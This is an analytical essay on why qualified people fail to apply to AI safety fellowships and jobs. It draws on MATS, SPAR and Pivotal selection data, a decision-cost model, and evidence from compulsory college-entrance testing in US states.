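# Qualified people who do not apply, and what their absence costs AI safety recruiting

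## What underapplication is and how AI safety recruits

Underapplication occurs when qualified people who would be worth considering for a post or programme do not apply. Researchers have studied it mostly in ordinary labour markets, in education and at academic conferences. It also matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through technical research and policy work. The field is small, its organisations repeatedly say they need more people, and much of its recruiting starts with an open call for applications.

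A *qualified non-applicant* is someone who would have had a realistic chance of being selected but did not apply. The reason may be *self-screening*, which means deciding, before any employer sees you, that you are not good enough or not suitable. People who self-screen judge themselves against *the bar*, the level of ability or experience that selection actually requires, which outsiders can usually only guess. The *applicant pool* is everyone who applies in a given round, and nearly all of what AI safety organisations know about potential recruits comes from it.

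Underapplication in this sense excludes people who have never heard of an opening, since they have made no decision about it. Wider advertising would reach them. It also excludes people who apply and are rejected. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what the field has published about its hiring, Zurek (2026) worries that fellowships lose promising candidates more or less at random, because reviewers have little time for each form and even the best assessment methods predict performance only moderately well. Since those candidates already applied, better reviewing would help them but encouragement would not.

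Lack of interest in the job is harder to tell apart from self-doubt. *When to Apply?* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2021), a study of application decisions, opens with Donna Strickland, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018 while still an associate professor. Asked why she was not a full professor, she answered that she had never applied. She explained in Times Higher Education's *More than a woman* (2018) that colleagues pointed the post out to her each time it came up, but she could not see what she would get for all the work of applying. She did not think the promotion was worth having, though her first answer alone could be mistaken for self-doubt.

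### The decision to apply

Coffman and colleagues put the decision into one line. A person applies if

P(A₁) + (1 − P)(A₀) − c ≥ A

A₁ is the payoff from applying and getting the position, such as salary or recognition. A₀ is the payoff from applying and failing. The *application cost*, c, includes the time, money, effort and risk of rejection that applying involves. A is the outside option, which is what the person has if they don't apply. Often A₀ equals A, because an unsuccessful applicant goes back to the outside option, but A₀ can be lower if, for example, someone must give up a current position to apply. P is the person's perceived probability of success, which may be far from the real one. The formula describes a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result. Someone who dislikes risk will want better odds before applying.

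When A₀ equals A, the condition simplifies to P ≥ c / (A₁ − A), which means applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least the cost divided by the gain. Strickland had almost nothing to gain, so almost any cost was too high.

For an example with numbers, take one of the fictional cases in Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post with a calculator for people considering Pivotal's research fellowship. An early-career professional would earn £16,000 by staying in their job, so A and A₀ are both £16,000. The fellowship offers about £7,500 in stipend and expenses, and the professional values its mentorship, contacts and social benefit at another £10,000, which makes A₁ £17,500. Three hours on the form at £60 an hour put c at £180. The professional guesses a 10% chance. The left side of the inequality is then £1,750 + £14,400 − £180 = £15,970, which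 is £30 too little, and they stay away. (Pivotal also credits every applicant with £10 for what the process teaches, which does not change the answer.)

The break-even chance here is 180/1,500, or 12%. Cutting the form to two hours lowers it to 8%, so the same person applies. That makes them a *marginal applicant*, someone who applies only because of an invitation, a change of wording or a lower cost. If the form still takes three hours but the real chance was 20% all along, applying would have been worth £16,120 on average, £120 more than not applying. The professional loses that £120 by underestimating P, and the programme misses a candidate with a better chance than most.

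Pivotal's other case is an undergraduate who values an hour at £20, would spend four hours on the form, and would otherwise earn £3,000. Adding £8,000 of intangible value to the same £7,500 and subtracting the £3,000 leaves a gain of £12,500. The application takes £80 of time, so the break-even chance is 80/12,500, or about 0.6%. The undergraduate should therefore apply even at the 2% chance they give themselves, though the professional should not apply at 10%. An undergraduate who doesn't apply must either think their chance is below 0.6% or dislike applying more than they mind losing the four hours.

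Pivotal wrote the post partly out of concern that very promising people see an acceptance rate of 3.5% and assume it is their own chance of getting in. A reader who replied agreed that the rate is a poor guide, since a few applicants probably have a very good chance and the great majority almost none. But the reader also defended not applying, because many applicants are choosing between one application and another, most forms bring no feedback, and repeated rejection is demoralising. Pivotal answered that people can account for this by valuing their time more highly, which raises c in the formula. This works formally, but it makes c a private number that no programme can observe, and a large enough c can justify any decision not to apply.

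### Two beliefs behind one probability

Coffman and colleagues split P into a belief about one's own ability and a belief about where the bar is. People rate their chance higher the further above the bar they think they are. Suppose the real bar is 70 out of 100 and people apply whenever they think they reach it, a simplification Coffman and colleagues also use. Four people can then make the following mistakes.

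| Real ability | Believed ability | Believed bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 65 | 70 | Qualified, stays out |
| 65 | 75 | 70 | Unqualified, applies |
| 75 | 75 | 80 | Qualified, stays out |
| 65 | 65 | 60 | Unqualified, applies |

Misjudging the bar and misjudging oneself need different treatment. If the employer announces that the bar is 70, the person who thought it was 80 should apply and the person who thought it was 60 should drop out. But the announcement won't change the decision of a qualified person who already knew the bar and believes they are a 65. That person needs evidence about themselves, perhaps a test result or an assessment from someone whose judgement they trust.

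Coffman and colleagues developed the model to study gender. Earlier research had shown that in fields people associate with men, women rate their own ability lower than equally able men do. Coffman's team found that women also set a higher bar for any applicant. *Whether to Apply*, the version later published in *Management Science*, reports that qualified women applied more often when the requirements were less ambiguous, including in an experiment with real job seekers.

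### From course to fellowship to job

AI safety has no licence or standard degree that marks a person as ready, so outsiders have few ways to tell where the hiring bar is. Many people begin with an introductory course, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people who run organisations in the field. Several said that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone enough background to be hired if they also had talent or one to three years of relevant experience.

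Researchers usually enter AI safety through a mentored fellowship, a few months of paid, full-time work on a project under an established researcher. MATS, one of the best known, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. The round starting in January 2027 pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. MATS has 631 alumni by its own count, and says 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the company that makes the Claude models, lasts four months, and fellows choose from projects that mentors propose. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. The program does not require a doctorate, publications or previous work in machine learning. In policy, GovAI, a research organisation in London, pays fellows £12,000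 for three months on a topic they choose, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. OpenAI (2026) has added a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026.

The field also recruits for jobs at AI companies, nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers rely above all on having worked with a candidate directly, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. A fellowship provides that direct experience, so people who screen themselves out of one lose the chance to earn the reference that later employers trust most, as well as three months' stipend.

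People who would rather run things than do research have no such route into the field. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field's growth, said the shortage of competent generalists (programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff, founders) was one of its largest gaps. They argued that capable junior people end up in research fellowships because there is no equivalent for generalists, and announced a residency as a first step.

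### How selection works

The selection stages are much the same across programmes. Applicants first fill in a written form about their background and motivation. They may then take a timed test, such as GovAI's 20-minute test of abstract reasoning or the coding test MATS gives some applicants. Next comes a work sample, a small piece of the actual job, which GovAI pays candidates to do. Interviews and reference checks come near the end. Mentors have a large say at MATS because applicants apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors who look for different things. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that for the summer 2026 cohort, a language model graded applications against a rubric, the score largely decided which 600 or so people the streams would review, and the streams then ranked them.

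How far such a score can be trusted depends on its *selection validity*, the correlation between people's scores and how well they later perform. Programmes have trouble measuring this because they see performance only from the people they admitted, most of whom had high scores. The narrower range of scores weakens the correlation they observe, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

Because selection comes in stages, applicants do not commit to all of c at the start. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* points out that an initial form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, which may be less time than people spend wondering whether to fill it in. Whether this holds depends on how a programme arranges its stages. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), an unsuccessful applicant to MATS, logged 22 hours, 17 of them on the general and stream-specific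 forms that came before any test. MATS shortened the application for the following round and said that most people finish it in one or two hours.

The programmes also try to discourage people from ruling themselves out. MATS and GovAI both invite applications from people who miss some of the listed criteria, and Anthropic urges readers "not to exclude yourself prematurely". Readers learn from these statements that the bar is lower than the listed qualifications suggest, but they do not learn where it is or anything new about their own ability.

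### Hundreds of applicants, empty posts

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side, reports that some organisations receive hundreds of applications for a single post, in one case 670. Yet posts stay open for months. Several interviewees were puzzled by this. Underapplication would explain it if the people who could do the work are not among the applicants.

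Other explanations also fit. Teichman's interviewees described a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, which pushes organisations to hire only those who can work almost alone. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, some hiring teams openly prefer an empty post to a wrong hire. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of good applicants. In government, pay is also a factor. When Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared, the office still had no head for its safety unit, and its advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies offer. People who pass over those posts may be making the same choice as Strickland.

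For generalist roles, the problem may be a shortage of qualified people. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* says that research roles draw dozens of qualified applicants, while other roles often draw only a few. If Kairos and Constellation are right that people have nowhere to acquire generalist skills, there may be few qualified non-applicants to find, and encouraging people to apply will not produce more. Application counts cannot settle the question, because they leave out everyone who did not apply.

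How much a programme loses when a qualified person does not apply depends on whether it has places to spare. A *place-limited* programme has more suitable applicants than places, so one more strong applicant who gets in displaces someone else, and the programme gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. An *applicant-limited* programme has too few suitable applicants to fill its places, so one more suitable person takes an empty place and the programme gains everything that person contributes.

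A programme's acceptance rate does not show whether it is place-limited or applicant-limited. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* starts from the premise that far more people apply than organisations can accept, which suggests that programmes are generally place-limited. But Zurek, drawing on her own then-unpublished research, says that many technical fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants and that many nonetheless take fewer people than they have room for. She found the same at a few of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships she counted, and cautiously takes it as a sign that they had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements. A fellowship with 1,000 applications, 30 places and 25 fellows is applicant-limited at an acceptance rate of 2.5%. But the programme itself judges who is "suitable", and the five empty places could also mean that its reviewers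 set the bar too high, or turned down five people who would have done well.

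## What safety programmes' records and candidates' accounts show

### How many people apply

The most detailed figures on applicants come from MATS's summer 2026 round. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied, 1,991 passed an automated first screen, 804 reached review by the streams, and 189 made it onto at least one stream's ranked list. Of those 189, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. In an overview dated 10 May 2026, MATS (2026) counted about 600 people at the last stage.

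The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own website, so it needs checking. Its pages give different numbers for the middle of the process. The last stage has 600 people in one place, 804 in another and 1,059 in MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. MATS's own page for the round, *Summer 2026*, lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which match the analysis, but it gives no applicant count and doesn't mention the analysis.

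Figures for the previous year provide a better check on the unsigned analysis. In a comment headed *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, someone writing for MATS put the acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows for that round, so the 7% implies about 1,400 completed applications, close to the 1,454 in the unsigned analysis. The analysis therefore very probably uses MATS's real data, though its commentary describes its tables incorrectly in several places.

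The 4.3% also implies about 2,280 first-stage applicants in summer 2025, slightly more than applied in 2026. Completed applications rose by half between the two summers, but the number of people who began one may not have risen. MATS's shorter form may have led fewer people to give up halfway. About 800 people started the 2025 process but did not complete it. MATS may have turned some of them away between stages. The rest decided to apply and then stopped, and they are the closest these records come to a count of people put off by the application itself.

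The larger Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) matches mentees with research projects that mentors propose. Kairos (2026), which runs it, reports 6,000 applications in the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. Kairos doesn't say whether the 6,000 counts people or applications to individual projects, and one person can apply to many projects. If it counts people, the expected acceptance rate is at least 8%.

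Fewer figures are available for the other programmes. Pivotal planned for about 25 fellows in its summer 2026 round. If the 3.5% acceptance rate in the title of Pivotal's earlier post held for that round, about 700 people applied. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and 200 or more have since taken part. GovAI's page for its winter 2027 fellowship doesn't list the number of applicants or places. Tobias H, writing for Pivotal, puts the acceptance rate at many AI safety programmes at 1–5%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants as recently as summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone.

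Adding these counts together would not give the number of people trying to enter the field, because someone who applies to five programmes appears in five totals. According to MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, some MATS applicants were also under consideration for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

### Who is in the pool

Many MATS applicants choose several research tracks, so the rows below overlap and the offers add up to more than 126.

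| Track | Applied | Reached stream review | Offers | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% |

Of the MATS tracks, compute infrastructure had the fewest applicants and the lowest offer rate. A shortage of suitable applicants could explain this, but so could a very small number of places, and MATS doesn't report how many places each track had.

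MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four rounds. Among applicants whose gender MATS recorded, the share of women rose from 24% to 31% (430 of 1,373 in the latest round). In the latest round, 7.0% of the women passed selection, compared with 8.3% of the men. Women passed at a higher rate than men in two of the four rounds and at a lower rate in the other two. Across all four rounds, 77 of 989 women (7.8%) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) passed.

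Women who apply to MATS do not pass more often than men, but this is only weak evidence against self-screening there. If women set themselves a higher bar before applying, as Coffman and colleagues found elsewhere, those who applied should be stronger on average and pass more often. However, reviewers might rate women's applications lower, which would hide the difference, or men and women might apply with different experience. The 2026 figures also leave out some 830 applicants with no recorded gender, who received far fewer offers than the rest.

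MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a drift towards less formally qualified applicants, but its table shows the opposite over the four rounds before summer 2026. The share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%, and the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The table then puts the doctoral share at 8% for summer 2026, but that column adds up to only 75%, so the drop may be an error. The tables on the pool's make-up leave out country and years of work experience, which matter a good deal for a field that says it wants senior people from outside.

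In MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, streams ranked applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation more often than applicants without one, by 12.4 percentage points. Applicants with references from government, policy and other industries had a lower chance of being ranked. People with insider references probably have other strengths too, so the reference itself may make little difference. Still, a mid-career civil servant who thinks their chance at MATS is below average may be right. Staying away because of an accurate estimate is different from being qualified and screening oneself out by mistake.

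### What an application can predict

MATS has tested how well it recognises good applicants, which partly determines how many it misses. In the three rounds before summer 2026, applicants took the same standard coding test. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings of the people admitted. If one successful and one unsuccessful applicant were picked at random, the successful one would have the higher coding score 70–78% of the time, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to admission. Among the 57 to 71 fellows in each round, however, the rank correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

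That recommendation runs into range restriction, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Say that a score and later performance correlate at r across all applicants, and that the spread of scores among those admitted (their standard deviation) is a fraction u of the spread among all applicants. If the programme selects on that score alone, and the usual statistical assumptions hold, the correlation among those admitted is

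r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a programme admits the top 5% of applicants by a normally distributed score, the scores of those admitted have about 37% of the original spread. A real correlation of 0.4 between score and later performance, which would make the test useful, then appears as 0.16 among those admitted. With 70 fellows, the margin of error on a correlation is about plus or minus 0.24, so a useful test could easily produce a result near zero.

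Another distortion arises because MATS did not select on the coding test alone. An applicant with a weak coding score needed some other strength to get in, perhaps a good publication record. Fellows with low coding scores therefore tend to have other strengths, which raise their mentors' ratings. As a result, a test can look useless or even harmful among fellows even when it separates good applicants from bad ones in the whole pool. The results are a fair reason to ignore small differences in coding scores when choosing between strong candidates, but they do not show that the people with the lowest scores would have done just as well.

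The same problem affects a check against an outside standard. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the MATS streams and set its applicants a five-hour engineering task, designed independently of MATS's scoring. Among the 87 people who completed it, MATS found a correlation of 0.05 between its own overall score and the task result, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already cleared several stages, and MATS warns of severe range restriction. Similarly, in medicine, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that no measure of applicants to MD-PhD programmes, alone or in combination, predicted how they performed once admitted.

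According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the application data together explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three rounds. The overview's summary, "at most ~25%", is too low for two of those rounds. Small samples inflate the figures. Each regression has only 55 to 67 fellows, and seven meaningless predictors would explain about 13% of the variation among 55 people by chance. Range restriction has the opposite effect, making the data look less informative than they would be across all applicants. The ratings are also a crude measure, since mentors score four qualities but mostly record one overall impression.

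Even with those corrections, a written application leaves a lot unknown. A fellow's success depends partly on things settled after selection, such as the project and the match with a mentor. People who judge from their own CV that they would do badly are relying on much the same information as an application contains, though they also know things about themselves that no form records.

In the same round, MATS would have lost several candidates its mentors wanted if it had relied only on the central score. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, runs his own selection process alongside the main one. MATS found 14 of his trainees who had failed the central score, and streams ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's process. MATS also let through 14 people with outstanding coding scores who would otherwise have stopped at the second stage. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers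 among those who had advanced normally. Both groups are tiny, and a place on a ranked list is only a mentor's forecast of good work. Everyone in both groups had also applied, so these results are not direct evidence about people who don't.

The overview also says that the quality of fellows depends more on the applicant pool than on the scoring method. Its evidence is that mentors' ratings averaged 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in four successive rounds while the selection process changed. If correct, this would be a reason to look for people outside the pool. However, mentors may rate fellows against others in the same round, in which case the average would stay flat even if everyone improved. The commenter for MATS who gave the acceptance rates also says that mentors' ratings have consistently risen, which is hard to reconcile with the overview's analysis.

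### People who apply again

About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 86 of the 567 returning applicants (15.2%) and 102 of the 1,633 first-timers (6.2%).

The analysis's own figures suggest that streams favour returning applicants over first-timers, although its conclusion is that most of the advantage comes from the early stages and that streams do not treat the two groups very differently. Among people in the empirical track who reached the streams, 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers made a ranked list. The ratio shrinks from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grows from 9 percentage points to 11. The two groups had almost the same average score by then (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors apparently saw something in returning applicants that the score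 did not capture.

Some repeat applicants will have learned more about AI safety, or about how to fill in the form. Others may have returned because they came close the first time, while weaker applicants gave up. MATS asked whether people had applied before but didn't link their answers to their earlier results, so it cannot separate improvement from self-selection. The 15.2% success rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of a particular rejected person's chance next time.

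MATS has records on one group of non-applicants, the former applicants who did not apply again. It received about 4,800 completed applications in the four rounds before summer 2026. Even allowing for repeat applicants and people who were accepted, most former applicants did not return. MATS has scored many of them and could work out how many were close to selection when they last applied.

### Why some people hold back

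Marius Hobbhahn writes in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) that, while finishing a doctorate in machine learning in 2022, he expected to find an AI safety job easily because everyone said the field needed researchers. He preferred only five or six organisations to independent research, and he estimated a 5–20% chance of an offer from each and about a 50% chance of at least one. He reached the final stage several times but received no offers. He later hired for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and conducted 70 to 100 interviews in a year.

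Hobbhahn concluded that there are far more good applicants than positions, and that even one of the top five candidates for a post should expect rejection. He also thinks the bar for applying is much lower than many people assume, especially those with impostor syndrome. These views are compatible because someone with a 15% chance at a job they badly want will probably be rejected but should still apply. He suggests applying if you would accept an offer and expect to get through the first interview, though he says even this may be too strict. But he met only people who had applied, so his view of what others assume comes from conversation and his own earlier doubts.

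A psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety also describes impostor feelings as common in the field. In an illustrative case, a policy graduate hesitates because everyone else seems exceptionally clever, then wins a place on a fellowship and works 80 hours a week for fear of being exposed. This client applied despite the feelings, and therapy clients are more likely than their colleagues to be struggling, so the account supports the view that the problem exists but doesn't show how often it stops people from applying.

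Another explanation is that people think better candidates will probably apply. Someone active in effective altruism, a movement from which AI safety draws many of its people, wrote of meeting a person about once a week who would not apply to an organisation for this reason. The writer suspected that the better candidates were often staying away for the same reason, and saw no connection between how good people were and whether they reasoned this way. This resembles the bystander effect, in which witnesses to an emergency hold back because they assume somebody else will help.

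The *candidate bystander* account covers two reasons for not applying. One person thinks "they will choose someone better", which is a low estimate of P, the chance of success. Another thinks "they might choose me, but the next person would be nearly as good". This person may have a high P and still see little point in applying, because they value the job for the difference they would make to its results. In the earlier formula, their A₁, the payoff from getting the position, is low. Information about the selection standard could help the first person, while the second needs to know who else has applied.

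Suppose two people could do a job at levels 90 and 88, and the best of the other candidates could do it at 60. The first doesn't apply, expecting that the second will and that the employer will lose 2. If the second reasons the same way, the employer hires at 60 and loses 30. A candidate rarely knows how strong the next-best applicant is, but the employer does once applications are in, so the writer advised candidates to ask. The writer predicted that employers would sometimes reply that they had no runner-up.

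One reader of that post replied that such worries had kept them out of jobs in effective altruism for years. Surveys had put the average IQ on LessWrong, a forum popular in AI safety, at 140 or more, and the reader, who had scored about 135, expected almost never to be a leading candidate. The reader reversed that conclusion when a later estimate put the average nearer 128, though their ability had not changed and neither average was the hiring standard for any job.

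It is unclear how common this reasoning is. One person's weekly conversations are a small and unsystematic sample, though unusual in including people who did not apply. Application numbers suggest that people often apply despite expecting competition. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 its most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular only five. SPAR says that well-known mentors and prestigious organisations attract the most applications. Someone who expected strong competition for every project would have been badly wrong about the one with five applications. They might also have overestimated how strict its requirements were, since SPAR says it has accepted many people who did not meet every one.

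SPAR's acceptance rates also rise with the number of projects a person applies to, from 13% for one or two to 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. Extra applications appear to help, but less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. At about 9% per application, which fits the first group, someone who sent four would have a 31% chance of acceptance and someone who sent eight about 53%. The gap is probably because mentors agree to some extent about whom they want, or because people who apply widely include more projects that do not suit them.

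### Experienced people who stop trying

The interviewers who heard of 670 applications for a single post also talked to 18 experienced professionals about trying to enter the field. They averaged 15 years of work in areas such as law, government and technology, and 13 called this the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine candidates did not know which qualifications or experience employers wanted. A public health official who read the study replied that several people in AI safety had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for the work, which fits the pattern in MATS's references.

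Seven of the professionals eventually felt they could not continue. They may become qualified non-applicants, but impostor feelings would be a poor explanation, because they had already spent hundreds of hours trying. They had learned first-hand that the process was long, that rejections came without reasons, and that employers had trouble judging experience from other fields. As a result, they raised their estimate of c in the formula and lowered their estimate of P. Encouragement alone offers them little, but a shorter process or useful feedback might bring some back.

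The interviews cannot be used to estimate a rate. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about recruitment in AI safety, so they were already interested and making an effort. Anyone who had ruled themselves out at the start had little reason to take part, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found work in the field from those still looking.

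Employers' accounts suggest that CVs can be a poor guide to who is qualified. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background excelled. Recruiters also complained of CVs tailored so closely to the advertisement that they could not be genuine, and of applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. A pool of 670 applications may therefore include quite a small number of people who can do the job.

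### More talent than places

Many people in the field think it already attracts more good people than it can use, and MATS's waiting list supports them. In summer 2026, its streams ranked 63 people beyond the 126 who received offers, so in its mentors' judgement MATS had more suitable candidates than places. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places. Kairos says many of SPAR's additional applications are of lower quality, but the number of good ones has also risen, and many applicants cite recent AI incidents as the reason for their interest. For these programmes, recruiting more applicants could mean more reviewing and more rejections without many more researchers.

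A shortage of willing mentors only partly explains why places are limited. For summer 2025, MATS had applications from 115 prospective mentors and ran the programme with 57. For the following winter, it accepted 27% of mentor applicants. Some of the others may have been unsuitable, but money, office space and staff presumably also limit the number of places.

Kairos reports that the supply of researchers has matured, while generalists remain scarce. Yet the post that drew 670 applications was in special projects, which is generalist work. An employer can have many applicants and still face a shortage if few of them can do the job, or if it cannot tell which ones can.

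None of these records can show how many qualified people never applied. MATS's streams found 189 of 2,203 applicants worth ranking, and those figures would be the same whether 20 or 2,000 equally good people had decided not to apply. The candidates' accounts make it likely that some qualified people did decide not to, but estimating the rate would require a list of everyone who could have applied and a measure of their ability taken before they decided.

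## Records that count qualified people who never apply

Employers can't measure the ability of people who never applied, but schools sometimes can, because a state can make every pupil sit a test that used to be voluntary. Comparing the results with those from earlier years or neighbouring states then shows roughly how many of the high scorers would have volunteered.

If Q people are qualified and A of them would apply unprompted, the number missing for every 100 qualified applicants is

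100 × (Q − A) / A

A result of 50 means that 50 of every 150 qualified people, or a third, are absent. A compulsory test removes the fee, the journey, the form and the choice all at once, so we can't tell from the ratio alone why those people are absent.

### College entrance tests

Almost all selective American colleges used to require an entrance test, either the ACT or the SAT. In 2007 Michigan began giving the ACT to every public high school student in the second-to-last year, free and during school hours. Hyman (2017), in *ACT for All*, found that before the change, for every ten poor students who took a test and scored high enough to count as ready for college, another five would have scored that high but took neither test. He used records of about 700,000 students, according to Education Week (2017).

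Brookings' *ACT/SAT for all* reports that the share of students taking a test rose from 54% to nearly 99%, which revealed 230 more high scorers for every 1,000 already known. Among low-income students, only 35% of whom had been taking a test, the increase revealed 480 more for every 1,000. Hyman set the bar for college readiness at an ACT score of 20, just below the national average of 21.

These figures also show that students sorted themselves by ability, though imperfectly. Before the policy, nearly twice as many low-income students skipped the tests as took them. If the two groups had been equally able, the policy would have found about 1,860 more high scorers for every 1,000 already identified, but it found 480. A low-income student who skipped the tests was only about a quarter as likely to be college-ready as one who took a test. Most of those who skipped would have scored below the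 bar, but a third of the college-ready students from poor families were in that group.

Cost probably explains some of this. Chalkbeat's *When states pay for the SAT or ACT* mentions a fee of $30 to $50, the trip to a test centre on a Saturday, and fee waivers that few students use. Brookings cites a study of high school seniors in Boston that found few low-income students had decided against college. More often they had missed a deadline, made a mistake on a form or not taken a required class. Michigan removed several of these obstacles at once, so we can't tell how much of Hyman's ratio comes from self-screening, cost or oversights.

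Goodman (2013), in *Learning from the Test*, tried to separate the reasons using Colorado and Illinois, where the ACT became compulsory for students graduating from 2002 onward. By comparing them with neighbouring states, Goodman estimated that 45% of Colorado's students and 39% of Illinois's took the test only because it was required. Between 40% and 45% of these students scored at least 18, a common threshold at the least demanding selective colleges. They came from poorer families than students who would have taken it voluntarily, and were more often boys and more often from schools with many minority students.

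Goodman's estimates for 2004 give the following ratios at different scores.

| ACT score | Colorado: missing per 100 volunteers | Illinois: missing per 100 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 67 | 54 |
| 21–24 | 35 | 31 |
| 25 or more | 46 | 20 |
| All scores of 18 or more | 48 | 34 |

Some of the missing students may have been planning to take the SAT, which Goodman's counts leave out. In Illinois the ratio falls steadily as scores rise, but in Colorado it does not. About a fifth of all students in both states scored 25 or more, so even the top band is far less selective than a fellowship that admits one applicant in twenty. The table can't show whether the ratio keeps falling at the fellowship's level of selectivity.

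To find out why students stayed away, Goodman used much the same break-even rule as Coffman and colleagues. The gain was the extra value to a student of attending a selective college rather than an unselective one. Goodman put the cost of the test at no more than $150, counting a $50 fee and four hours of the student's time at a generous $25 an hour. By one estimate, attending a selective college raises lifetime earnings by about $80,000, so a student who wanted to go should have taken the test even if it had only a 0.2% chance of getting them in. A much more cautious calculation raised the break-even chance to 3%.

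The real chance was far higher. Of every 100 newcomers, about 50 scored high enough and about 10 went on to a selective college. Nobody knows how many of the 50 low scorers also wanted to go. If all of them did, 10 out of 60 interested students succeeded, or one in six, which is the lowest the success rate could be. Goodman's lower bound is 16%. Even if a selective college were worth only $5,000 more, a 16% chance of getting in would be worth $800, over five times the cost of the test.

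The fee and the four hours therefore explain little of why students who wanted a selective college didn't take the test. Goodman concludes that many of them badly underestimated their chances. But this conclusion relies on Goodman's assumption that each student considered the test and decided against it. The results would look the same if some had never thought about it, or had meant to register and missed the deadline, as the students in Boston did. Self-screening is plausible as the main reason, but the data don't establish it.

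The effect on enrolment is also less certain than the test-score results. Goodman found that the number of students from the two states going to selective colleges rose by 10–20%, while the total number going to college did not change. The rise disappeared when Goodman allowed each state its own long-run trend, and returned only when the model let the effect build up over several years. Tennessee later made the ACT compulsory without changing its other school policies, and its selective enrolment rose by about 15%, though Goodman had only one year of data after the change. In Michigan, Hyman found small increases in enrolment at four-year colleges. He compared schools that already had a test centre with schools that did not, as the Fordham Institute's *How mandatory college entrance exams affect matriculation* explains.

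About 80% of Goodman's high-scoring newcomers did not go to a selective college. Some were presumably not interested, and others may have been put off later by tuition fees or the colleges' own applications. The number of qualified people who stay away is therefore much larger than the number a programme could recruit. The difference is probably larger still for a research career, because Goodman's students were mostly going to college anyway and only changed which one, whereas an adult who takes up a fellowship may have to leave a job.

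Adults also know more about their abilities than 16-year-olds do, because they have degrees and work experience to go by. That should make the ratio smaller. But AI safety programmes lack the fairly well-known score thresholds that colleges have, which should make it larger. Neither effect has been quantified, so a figure of 34 or 48 per 100 is only a sign that large ratios are possible.

Dropping a test requirement does not give students the evidence about themselves that taking the tests did. Many colleges made the tests optional between 2018 and 2021, partly to widen access, but *Test-Optional College Admissions* reports that the change did not lead students from underrepresented groups to apply to elite colleges at higher rates.

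### Gifted classes in Florida

Florida's gifted classes admit children who score at least 130 on an IQ test, or 116 if they are still learning English or qualify for free or cheaper school lunches because of low family income. In one large district, teachers and parents used to decide which children to refer for the IQ test. From 2005 the district gave every second-grader, aged seven or eight, a non-verbal reasoning test that took less than an hour, and referred the high scorers for the IQ test. It did not change the IQ thresholds.

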